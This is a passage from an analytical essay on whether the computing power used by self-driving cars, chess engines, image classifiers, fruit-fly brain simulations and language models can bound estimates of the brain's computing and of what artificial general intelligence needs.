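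Sanders's point about training is harder to dismiss. A company can get a car to drive on little running compute by spending heavily on training, with millions of miles on the road and billions in simulation. He thought that with a billion real miles and a trillion simulated ones, even 1e12 FLOP/s might be enough. But if general thinking needed an equivalent amount of experience, the training might be too expensive for anyone, and the compute a car needs to drive would then be a poor guide to the compute AGI needs. He also noted that people can sleepwalk but can't reason in their sleep, and that walking may engage a tenth of the human brain, although animals with much smaller brains walk perfectly well.

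### Other brain estimates give other answers

Christiano took the 1e17 figure from his opponent's forecast, and other figures give completely different results. For the car, a reasonable example is AI4, the computer in Tesla's current models. It performs about 500 TOPS, or 5e14 operations per second, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026). The table gives the brain share for each combination, with AI4's speed relative to that share in brackets.

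| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Driving uses 1% | Driving uses 10% | Driving uses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e11 (car 5,000 times faster) | 1e12 (car 500 times faster) | 5e12 (car 100 times faster) |
| 1e15 | 1e13 (car 50 times faster) | 1e14 (car 5 times faster) | 5e14 (equal) |
| 1e17 | 1e15 (car 2 times slower) | 1e16 (car 20 times slower) | 5e16 (car 100 times slower) |
| 1e20 | 1e18 (car 2,000 times slower) | 1e19 (car 20,000 times slower) | 5e19 (car 100,000 times slower) |

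If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, and driving uses 10% of it, driving should take 1e14 FLOP/s. Christiano thought the cars of 2023 used that much, and AI4 has five times as much. On these estimates, cars use at least as much computing power for driving as the brain does.

The top row is a problem for the view that the brain itself does little computing. Byrnes calculated that the brain does at most 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, before reducing the figure further. If so, AI4 is faster than an entire human brain, yet it only drives, and driving would be an example of how wasteful present software is. Driving shows that machines need less computing than the brain only if one starts from a high estimate for the brain. The argument worked well against Sanders for that reason. It is strong against an estimate of 1e20 FLOP/s, because even if driving takes only 1% of the brain's computing,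 that is still 2,000 times what AI4 does.

If driving software is about as efficient as the brain, dividing AI4's speed by the share of the brain used for driving also gives an estimate for the whole brain. The estimate is 5e16 for a share of 1%, 5e15 for 10% and 1e15 for 50%, all within Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17. This applies Moravec's retina method to a much larger piece of behaviour. But it assumes that the car does the same job as the driver, which Sanders denied.

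The figure for the car is also rough. It counts low-precision operations at the chips' maximum speed. AI4 has two main chips, and Tesla originally used two processors in case one failed. If the second chip is only a backup, the car uses about half the advertised computing power to drive. That twofold error would hardly matter here, because the table covers nine orders of magnitude.

The share of the brain that driving uses is a bigger problem. People hold conversations while they drive on an empty motorway, so 50% seems too high there, but many stop talking at a difficult junction. A car's computer has to be fast enough for the junction, so the right comparison is probably the share a driver uses at the hardest moments, which nobody has measured.

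### From lane keeping to AI4

Tesla's first driver-assistance computer, from October 2014, used one forward-facing camera and Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. The chip ran at 500 megahertz and had 256 megabytes of memory, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*, a history of Tesla's driving software. Mobileye rated it at about 0.25 trillion operations per second (TOPS), using 2.5 watts. The computer could keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one in front. In 2016 Tesla switched to eight cameras and Nvidia's Drive PX2, and ten months later it added a second graphics processor as a backup.

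In April 2019 Tesla replaced the Nvidia processors with a chip of its own design, in a computer called Hardware 3 (HW3). HW3 performs 144 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and draws about 72 watts. According to 钛媒体, the new chip ran neural networks more than five times as fast as the Nvidia one. It also kept its arithmetic circuits busy about 80% of the time, much more than a general-purpose chip could, because Tesla had built it for a single job.

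These dates weaken one of Sanders's replies. He said that for more than a decade 1e14 FLOP/s had not been enough to drive. But Tesla's cars only reached 1e14 operations per second in 2019, and in 2014 they had about 1/400 of that. Some companies' test vehicles carried much bigger computers, but much of that decade of failure took place on weaker hardware than he assumed.

| Computer | In cars from | Rated speed (TOPS) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
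|---|---|---|---|
| comma 3X | 2023 | about 1 | about 30 |
| Tesla HW3 | 2019 | 144 | 68 per chip as published |
| Nvidia Orin | 2022 | 254 | about 205 |
| Tesla AI4 | 2023 | about 500 | 224 as published |
| Nvidia Thor | 2025 | 1,000 | about 273 |

Nvidia sells Orin and Thor to other carmakers. It also advertises Thor at 2,000 trillion operations per second, but only for 4-bit numbers. In the chips from Orin up, speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. Thor does four times as many operations per second as Orin but fetches only a third more data from memory.

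The comma 3X is a small device that sits behind the windscreen and contains a Qualcomm phone processor from 2018. It steers, accelerates and brakes in many ordinary cars, as long as the driver watches the road. It can do about 1e12 operations per second, the speed that Sanders suggested as a remote possibility, and AI4 can do about 500 times as many. But the comma 3X relies on the driver to catch its mistakes, and the computing power needed for driving seems to depend heavily on how rare mistakes have to be.

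Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs a large driverless taxi service in the United States, has published a great deal about its sensors and crashes but little about the speed of its computers. This leaves a gap in the argument, because Waymo provides the best evidence about driving without a person at the wheel, but the best-known figures for computing power come from Tesla.

### Why Hardware 3 fell short

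From 2019 Tesla told customers that every new car had "all the hardware needed for full self-driving". Some paid up to $15,000 for the software, called Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to Electrek (2026). In April 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that HW3, the computer in many of those cars, "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD", meaning self-driving that doesn't need anyone in the car to watch the road. Quartz (2026) reported that about 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras.

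Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability* (2026) reports that on the same call Musk named memory bandwidth as "the choke point" and said that HW3 had an eighth of AI4's. At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December, he said that Tesla had designed HW3 to have a third of AI4's bandwidth, and he blamed the rest of the gap on another company's circuit design inside the chip, which he compared to a hardware defect. He did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the problem, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). The published figures of 68 gigabytes per second for HW3 and 224 for AI4 fit a designed gap of about three. An eighth of AI4's figure is 28 gigabytes per second, or about 40% of what Tesla had advertised for HW3.

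Slow memory could severely limit a car's computer by restricting the size of the neural network it can run. If the computer has to read the whole network from memory 20 times a second, a memory speed of 28 gigabytes per second limits the network to at most 1.4 gigabytes. The limit would be 3.4 gigabytes at the advertised 68 gigabytes per second, and about 11 gigabytes at AI4's 224. Real software can keep some data on the chip and reuse it, which loosens these limits somewhat.

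Bandwidth may not have been the whole cause. Tesla had previously blamed HW3's failure on autonomy needing more computing than it expected. A former senior manager of Tesla's AI hardware development told the Chinese outlet 硅谷101, whose article 钛媒体 carried in September 2026, that the first test version of the chip had essentially nothing wrong with it. Volume production began after a slightly revised second version. The cars also need new cameras, a change unrelated to memory. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports that the company may face lawsuits over its broken promise, so a supplier's mistake is a more convenient explanation.

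Even without the fault, HW3 would have had less than a third of AI4's arithmetic and bandwidth, and AI4 has not yet met the promise either. Tesla's head of AI said on an earnings call in October 2026 that unsupervised driving would come to customers' cars in around the second quarter of 2027. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) points out that the company passed over a popular question on the same call about free upgrades for HW3 owners. The fault probably made an already marginal computer worse, and nobody has shown that a working HW3 would have been enough.

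The episode is a reason to be cautious about claims that a given amount of computing power is enough. Tesla designed the chip, wrote the software and collected the driving data, but in 2019 it still could not tell how much computing power the finished system would need.

### Tesla's claim that AI4 is enough

Musk now says the same about AI4. Asked on 22 November 2026 when new cars would get its successor, AI5, he replied, "Cars will remain at AI4. That's enough to solve superhuman driving" (Faisal 2026, *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*). AI5 will go first to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and to the data centres where Tesla trains its models. At the December meeting, Musk said he was very confident that AI4 could make driving ten times safer than human driving, and eventually perhaps a hundred times safer. He expects cars to move to AI5 some years from now, because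 AI4 uses an ageing manufacturing process.

He has some evidence. He told shareholders that the driving software ran about ten times more efficiently on AI4 than at the start of 2025. Several times he had thought the chip was exhausted, and each time the engineers found a way to double its performance again. FSD version 15, which Tesla began to release in North America on 21 November, has about ten times as many parameters as version 14 and runs on the same chip. (Parameters are the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns.)

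Musk credits training for these gains and says that the more computing Tesla uses for training, the more efficiently the model in the car runs. He calls training one of the company's largest expenses. Sanders described this trade-off, in which the small amount of computing needed to run a model hides the large amount used to train it. The efficiency of the car's computer therefore isn't evidence of how much computing an efficient learner would need.

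There are also commercial reasons for the claim. Volume production of AI5 will not start until about April 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw*, so Tesla has only AI4 cars to sell. Customers who expected a much better computer soon might wait for it. Rising memory prices have also doubled the cost of making AI4, and AI5 has much more memory.

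Tesla's plans suggest that AI4 lacks memory more than computing power. Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (2026) reported that in April Musk described an "AI4 Plus" for 2027, which would double each chip's memory from 16 to 32 gigabytes but add only 10% more computing power. In December two people familiar with the matter told The Information, for *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* (2026), that Musk had abandoned a planned car chip called AI4.5. Tesla may have concluded that AI4 is good enough, or that a better chip would cost too much.

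The figures for AI5 vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

- TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip* (2026) reports that one AI5 has five times the useful computing power of two AI4 chips, and also that its performance is 40 times that of its predecessor.
- EconoTimes gives ten times AI4's raw computing power, and up to 50 times its overall performance if Tesla designs the chip and the software together.
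- Faisal gives both ten times and twelve times, with about 96 gigabytes of memory.
- HardverFokusz's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026) gives 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS and says that Tesla has cut the memory to 72 gigabytes.

Several of these figures agree if AI4's 500 TOPS is the total for its two chips. Each chip then does 250 TOPS, and ten times that is 2,500 TOPS, which is also five times the pair's total. The 40-fold and 50-fold figures must include gains from memory or software, and Musk said such gains would vary by task. The tenfold figure is the useful one for comparing a chip with a brain. It would put AI5 at about 2.5e15 low-precision operations per second, more than Carlsmith's figure for the entire brain.

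### Whether more computing makes a better driver

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained models of many sizes on about 500,000 hours of driving. The models predicted how the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene would move next, and planned the car's own path. Prediction error fell as a power law of training compute, which means that cutting the error by a given percentage always requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Larger models also did better in simulations where the other road users responded to the car.

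For a fixed amount of training computing, they found it best to increase the size of the model about one and a half times as fast as the amount of data. Larger models also take more computing to run in the car. A small model can partly avoid this by generating many possible futures and grouping similar ones together, which made it as good as a larger model up to a point. Beyond that point, the larger model gave better results for the same amount of computing in use.

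These results make it hard to say how much computing driving takes, because driving kept improving with more computing, with no sign of the gains stopping. They also leave out the computing needed to turn camera pictures into a description of the scene, which is a large part of the job. The models started from a description in which other software had already found the road users.

### Crashes and remote helpers

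The comparison with a human driver only works if the cars drive about as well as one. Waymo's cars have a better crash record than human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo studied 56.7 million miles driven without a person at the wheel, up to January 2025. They compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the streets on which Waymo operates. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. By September 2025 Waymo had reached 127 million miles, and its rate of serious-injury crashes was still about 90% below the human rate.

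Insurance claims give a similar result. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims from more than 200 billion miles of human driving. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims per mile. The reductions were almost as large when Waymo was compared with newer human-driven cars that have modern safety equipment.

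These differences are too large to be due to chance. But the human comparison group includes drunk, tired and inexperienced drivers, so beating the average is easier than beating a sober, attentive person. The record is also too short to compare death rates reliably. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only one or two in 127 million miles.

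Tesla's figures are much harder to use. The company says that version 15 handles critical safety situations 25 times better than the previous version, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), but that only compares two versions of Tesla's own software. About 1.7 million people pay for the software, but they are supposed to watch the road, so their crash record reflects both the driver and the computer.

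Driverless taxis also get help from people. In unclear situations, a Waymo car can send a question to a remote worker, who picks an answer or suggests a path while the car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes. The head of Cruise, a rival that General Motors later closed, said in 2023 that Cruise's cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Tesla had 476 driverless taxis registered in Texas on 22 September 2026, including 67 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel. TMTPost (钛媒体) reports that remote operators can intervene there too.

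Even a few per cent matters a great deal for the comparison with the brain, because the remote worker uses a whole human brain to deal with the situations that are hardest for the software. If those situations need general understanding, the car's 5e14 operations per second are enough only for the rest of the driving. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how relying on remote workers can fail. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that the answers came late and some cars blocked traffic.

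### Sanders's tests in late 2026

Sanders listed several observations that would change his view of when AGI might arrive. If most cars and trucks still had human drivers in 2043, he would take it as a strong sign that AGI had not come, but it is far too early to check that. The others have a deadline of 2030.

He would become more doubtful about AGI if driverless taxis still struggled with crowded parking lots and rare situations. The power cut suggests that they sometimes still struggled in late 2025, though they have four years left to improve.

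His view would stay the same if driverless taxis spread across the United States while self-driving private cars, and taxis in the rest of the world, remained rare. Of the outcomes he considered, this is the closest to what has happened so far. Waymo was carrying passengers in five American metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, and Tesla has yet to deliver unsupervised driving to private owners. Sanders correctly predicted in 2018 that self-driving cars would appear as taxis years before individuals could buy them.

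He would move towards AGI if self-driving cars became better than people on many measures of driving. Lower crash rates alone would not be enough for him, because a company can achieve them by driving slowly or choosing easy routes. Waymo's cars have a lower crash rate than human drivers, but Waymo did not offer passengers motorway trips until November 2025, so for most of its record it avoided some roads that a human driver would have chosen.

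His view would change most if he saw a car quickly learn to drive in new places with new signs and rules. He expected that ability to lead to rapid expansion across all countries. Tesla's software now operates in about a dozen markets, and Finland and Italy approved it in the last quarter of 2026. But a driver has to supervise it in those countries, and regulators decide much of the timetable, so the number of countries is a poor measure of how well the software handles unfamiliar roads. A better measure would be how often drivers in a country that has just approved it have to take over, compared with drivers in California.

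Only this last ability bears directly on computing power. Sanders said he would greatly change his view that AGI needs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s if a car with 1e14 FLOP/s could handle any road as well as a person. He didn't say this about a car that is only safe on familiar roads.

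## Chess, image recognition and insect brains

The comparison for driving depends heavily on the brain estimate one starts from. Chess gives a much clearer result.

### Chess since Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rated Deep Blue's special-purpose chess chips at 3 million MIPS, or 3e12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the 1e14 he had estimated for the whole brain from the retina. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, "but hardly anyone else", could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the match as support for his brain estimate.

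The support was weak because nobody had an independent estimate of how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. A tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible. Moravec also assumed that championship chess needs as much computing as Deep Blue used, but later programs needed far less.

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a test from 2020, gives an idea of how much less computing power is needed. It reduced the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, could search until the program played no better than Kasparov. On the Elo scale, which measures chess players' strength, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 10 points out of 11. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 MIPS, which is roughly the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994 and 44,000 times slower than Deep Blue's chips.

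With that figure, Moravec's argument fails. If 68 MIPS matches a thirtieth of Kasparov's brain, the whole brain is equivalent to about 2,000 MIPS, only twice what Moravec allowed for the retina alone. The estimate of 1e14 can stand only if Kasparov used his brain with an efficiency of less than one in a million. That may well be true, but then chess is almost no guide to how much computing a brain does.

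In 2021 the same author repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time counting the positions that Stockfish searched for each move:

| Positions per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 273,000 | 3030 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

A computer searching about 90,000 positions per move would match Kasparov at chess. A good desktop processor of 2021 searches 71 million positions a second, so it would need about a thousandth of a second per move. In four thousandths of a second, it can search 273,000 positions and should beat any human player in a long match.

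The second test moved the date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. The later date looks cautious, because in the author's benchmarks a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 positions a second, or more than a million in the three minutes that championship players have for an average move. But programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs, so their ratings may not match human ones exactly, and the test did not limit memory to what a real 1990s computer would have had. These problems could shift the date by several years, which is far too little to cancel a factor of 44,000.

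Current chess engines are even stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish a rating of 3652 in April 2026. Against an engine with that rating, Kasparov at his 1997 strength would score about one point in a hundred games.

Stockfish searches far more positions than any person does. Some neural networks play without searching ahead, which is closer to how a grandmaster judges a position at a glance. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes one from Google DeepMind with 270 million parameters that uses about 4e11 FLOP per move. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, though it did worse against other programs. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a slightly stronger network that uses 1.3e10 FLOP per move, about a thirtieth as much. At one move per second, this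 second network would use roughly 1/80,000 of Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

### Chess and the insect brain

In 2018 Christiano said that playing chess much better than a human takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes found no explanation of this from Christiano and made a quick check in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program of 2017, probably has a network of fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses. If one parameter corresponds to one synapse, the network is at least 20 times smaller. Byrnes based the parameter count on online guesses about a related program that plays Go.

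Counting operations instead of parameters gives a different answer. AlphaZero's network applies the same parameters repeatedly across the board, so evaluating one chess position takes 1.8e9 FLOP, according to Monroe and Chalmers. Carlsmith's firing rates imply 1e8 to 1e9 FLOP/s for a bee's brain, assuming 1 FLOP per spike, although insect neurons may fire faster than that. A single evaluation therefore takes as many operations as a bee's brain performs in about 2 to 18 seconds, and AlphaZero evaluates hundreds or thousands of positions before each move.

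Stockfish at 68 MIPS runs about 7e7 instructions per second, just under the low figure for the bee. Christiano was therefore right about how much a chess program has to store and roughly right about how much computing the most efficient program needs, but not about AlphaZero. On Moravec's scale, where an insect is worth 1 MIPS, even Stockfish would need the computing power of 68 insects.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

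Playing chess didn't help our ancestors survive, so the brain may be very bad at it for its size. Carlsmith makes the same point about arithmetic, since multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes but takes a computer one FLOP. Vision is a better test of what a brain can do with its computing power, because recognising food and predators did matter for survival.

Carlsmith started with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category is among its top five guesses 95% of the time, which is about as good as a person. The network uses 1e9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s.

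He then had to guess how much of the visual cortex works on this kind of classification, and how much bigger the network would have to be to classify pictures as well as a person in every respect. For his middle estimate, he supposed that classification takes 1% of the visual cortex and that a fully human-level network would need 100 times the computing, or 1e12 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons by his count, so 1% of it is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

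| Share of visual cortex used | Allowance for a fully human-level network | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| 1% | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| 0.3% | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

The tenfold allowance is for the size of the picture, since EfficientNet-B2 takes in about 150,000 numbers, while a million nerve fibres leave the eye. The hundredfold allowance is based on a larger network that handles unusual photographs better. Carlsmith says he basically pulled the thousandfold allowance "out of thin air".

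There is some reason to compare image-recognition networks with the visual cortex. Networks that learn to classify pictures develop detectors for edges and curves, as the cortex does, and they predict the firing of its neurons better than earlier models did. But in one study of 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the picture shown explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. A network trained to recognise objects could account for about half of the variation that the picture explained. Carlsmith's rough calculation is that the network therefore accounts for about 7% of the activity.

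The visual cortex also does much more than sort pictures. It builds a three-dimensional scene, fills in gaps in a movement and keeps learning. People can probably tell apart more than 10,000 kinds of object, including "that one mug". A leading 2020 network needed about 300 times as much computing just to find and outline several objects in a picture as EfficientNet-B2 needs to name one. Carlsmith doubts most of all that the question makes sense, and he compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. He treats the result only as weak evidence that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 is not much too low.

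Vision models have since grown much larger. Meta's DINOv3, from 2025, has about 7 billion parameters and divides a small picture into 256 patches. At the usual two operations per parameter for each patch, one picture takes about 3.5e12 FLOP, some 3,500 times as much as EfficientNet-B2 needs. Processing ten pictures a second would still take less than half of an RTX 4090's computing power. DINOv3's output also helps other programs outline objects and judge distances, so it covers more of what the visual cortex does. Meta then used the large model to train much smaller ones, including a model with about 21 million parameters that needs about 1e10 FLOP per picture.

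None of this shows that machines see with less computing than brains do. If human vision takes between 3e11 and 1.5e16 FLOP/s, 1% of it is between 3e9 and 1.5e14 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith's guess of 1e12 for a human-level classifier is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing by assuming that the network and the cortex are about equally efficient, so it would be circular to use that estimate to show that machines are more efficient.

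### What bees, crows and flies can do

Animals with small brains also suggest that a capable mind might need little computing power. A honeybee can find its way home over several kilometres and dances to show other bees the direction of flowers. In a 2017 experiment in London, bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target for a drop of sugar water. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs. The raven, a close relative of these crows, has about 2.2 billion neurons, a fortieth of the human number, and its brain weighs about a hundredth as much as ours. If computing power scales with either neuron count or brain weight, and a human brain is equivalent to 1e15 FLOP/s, a raven's is equivalent to 1e13 to 2.5e13 FLOP/s, well within the range of a gaming computer.

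The fruit fly is the best place to check such figures, because biologists now have complete maps of its wiring. In 2024 a group of laboratories published a map of the brain of an adult female, which has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 the Janelia research campus, Google and partners released a map of a male (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is*). It covers about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the senses to the muscles.

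Running such a map takes little hardware. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) notes that the fly has fewer neurons and synapses than many artificial networks in everyday use. Its simulation of the female brain still needed 12 special chips, and ordinary software runs 4 to 14 times slower than a live fly. Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, fitted the entire male nervous system onto one cheap 80-megahertz chip, which simulated 100 milliseconds of activity in 87 milliseconds on average. The main difficulty was memory, since the state of all the neurons fit on the chip only after Ye found a way to compress it.

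The chip updates each neuron 10,000 times a second, which at about ten operations per update is 1.7e10 operations per second. By that count, Tesla's AI4 can do enough arithmetic for almost 30,000 flies. But Ye tested the chip on handwritten digits, not on anything a fly does. With a trained readout, it got 87% of them right, about as many as a simple classifier that works directly on the pixels.

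A simulation that runs fast enough may still not behave like a fly. The usual starting point is a 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues, in which every neuron has the same properties and the number of synapses sets the strength of each connection. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), Shiu's team tuned the model so that moderate activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would strongly activate a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The tuned model then correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

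Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, went further and put a fly's wiring into a simulated body. They used a map of a second female with 172,433 neurons, kept the settings of the 2024 model, and trained nothing. Twenty simulated flies then looked for sources of odour behind walls:

| Version | Odour sources reached |
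|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Real wiring, but with the same leg commands replayed and the senses off | 2% |
| Same number of connections per neuron, but to other neurons | 18% |
| Without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11% |
| Random walk | 7% |

This is strong evidence that much of the skill comes from the wiring, because rewiring the same neurons removed most of it. The task was easier than it sounds, though, because a fixed rule turned the firing of the leg neurons into forward steps, and the network only had to steer and set the pace. When Minnick and colleagues checked 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, seven passed outright. An odour activated 68% of the cells in one part of the mushroom body, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly, until they weakened one class of synapse. In this map, the moderate sugar signal that Shiu's group had used to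 tune the model produced no response.

Other groups add training. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring as the layout of a network that learns to walk. At a conference in November 2026, Janelia researchers presented a model that connects the nerve cord to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (科学网, 2026) reports that when the researchers prompted the model to turn left or right, the neurons that carry commands down from the brain fired much as they do in a living fly.

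Training makes the results harder to interpret. After the male map came out, people posted videos online of fly brains playing video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that the simulated fly playing Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other demonstrations, a flexible program added on top of the wiring produced the behavior. A wiring map also leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. As with the worm *C. elegans*, computing power is not what limits the simulations.

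### From single tasks to general thinking

These results might extend to thinking in general, because the first machine to master a task has usually used much more computing power than the task turned out to need. The computing power needed for chess fell by a factor of 44,000 from Deep Blue to Stockfish on an old desktop, and within a year the networks that play without search needed 30 times less. Based on chess, Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would "outcompete humans pretty badly" at them. He also said that people are very uncertain about how hard science is.

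The savings in computing power vary a lot between tasks. Computers play chess with about a ten-millionth of the computing power Carlsmith estimates for the brain. Machines and brains may need about the same amount to recognise objects, and on Carlsmith's estimate a car's computer probably does more computing than the part of the brain that drives. The savings are largest where evolution had the least reason to make the brain efficient. Science is a recent invention, so Byrnes expects the brain to be poorly adapted to it. But science also depends on much older abilities, such as learning from a few examples, using language and guessing what causes what. If those abilities take most of the computing, vision is a better guide than chess to how much computing power science needs.

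All of these comparisons also involve tasks that machines have already mastered. If machines tend to master the tasks that need the least computing power first, the comparisons will make thinking seem to need little, whether or not it does. Chess at least was not chosen after the fact, since researchers had treated it as a test of intelligence for decades before a machine won. Some tasks also remain unsolved because nobody knows how to do them. No robot can do everything a bee does, for example, yet a bee's brain needs very little computing power by any of the estimates above. Unsolved tasks therefore don't necessarily need a lot of computing power, but this does not show that general thinking needs little.

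A finished system built for one task can also need much less computing power than a system that could have learned any task. Monroe and Chalmers improved their small chess network more by giving it a better way to represent how squares relate to each other than they would have by doubling its size, but that improvement is useless outside board games. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a 2023 language model that could also write essays and computer code played chess at a rating of only about 1700, although it was certainly many times larger than their network. Insects are more like the specialized systems, because, as Moravec points out, a fly-sized genome is big enough to specify each connection in an insect's brain. The human genome is far too small to do this for our brains, so people have to learn most of what they know.

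The best reply is that a general mind doesn't have to use all its abilities at once. Byrnes gives the example of a man who looks at a painting and doesn't think of a friend's old drawing until the friend mentions it. Most of what he knows is inactive at any moment, so a machine might store a great deal and still do little computing per thought. This saves computing in recall, but less in learning. Byrnes himself suggests that large networks learn better than small ones because they keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, until the evidence rules out all but a few. Engineers can discard the rest after training, but a mind that has to keep learning can't. Byrnes thinks this kind of learning, working out unfamiliar tasks, is where people are still ahead of AI.

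Sanders's objection that a system can take little computing to run but a huge amount to train applies to chess too. Monroe and Chalmers trained their larger network on about 15 billion chess positions. Training on a position takes roughly three times as much computing as choosing a move, so the training took as much as choosing 45 billion moves. The practice games took far more. An earlier network had played 500 million of them, with about 200 positions per game and 600 evaluations per move. That makes 6e13 evaluations, compared with the single evaluation the finished network uses to choose a move.

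Moravec saw this as an advantage. Large computers at a factory could do the learning once and copy the results into any number of robots with modest processors, whereas every animal has to learn for itself. The objection doesn't refute premise 3, which is about the computing power needed to run a system. But the method depends on quick practice. A computer can play a game of chess against itself in seconds, while a new drug or business plan may take years to succeed or fail, so nobody can test 500 million of them.

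Finally, skill in familiar conditions may need far less computing power than skill in unfamiliar ones. When researchers tested image classifiers on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and places, accuracy fell by 40% to 45%. The larger network behind Carlsmith's middle estimate did better, though still not perfectly, and it used about 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2. Sanders guessed that robust driving also needs about 100 times as much computing as brittle driving. These figures suggest that estimates from narrow tests could be too low by a factor of 100, though both are rough and may agree only by chance.

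Unfamiliar situations don't always require more computing. In one game between two programs, Leela Chess Zero was losing to Stockfish but saved itself by building a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as an easy win for itself. Monroe and Chalmers's network recognised the draw without any search, but it had trained on 500 million games, so fortresses may have been familiar to it. A fairer test would change the rules, for instance by giving the knights a new move, and measure how much computing each program needed to play well again.

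## How much computing power general intelligence takes

The computing power a language model uses is better evidence about thinking in general than the computing power a chess program uses, because a language model can draft a contract and prove a theorem with the same parameters.

### The cost of a token

A language model writes one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. For each token, the computer multiplies signals by the model's parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which divide their parameters into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. In those models, only the active parameters, the ones used for that token, add to the arithmetic.

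A model with 30 billion active parameters therefore needs 6e10 FLOP per token. At 20 tokens a second, about six times as fast as people speak, it needs

30e9 parameters × 2 FLOP × 20 tokens per second = 1.2e12 FLOP/s.

That is about 800 times less than the 1e15 that Carlsmith estimated for the brain, and less than 2% of what an RTX 4090 can do.

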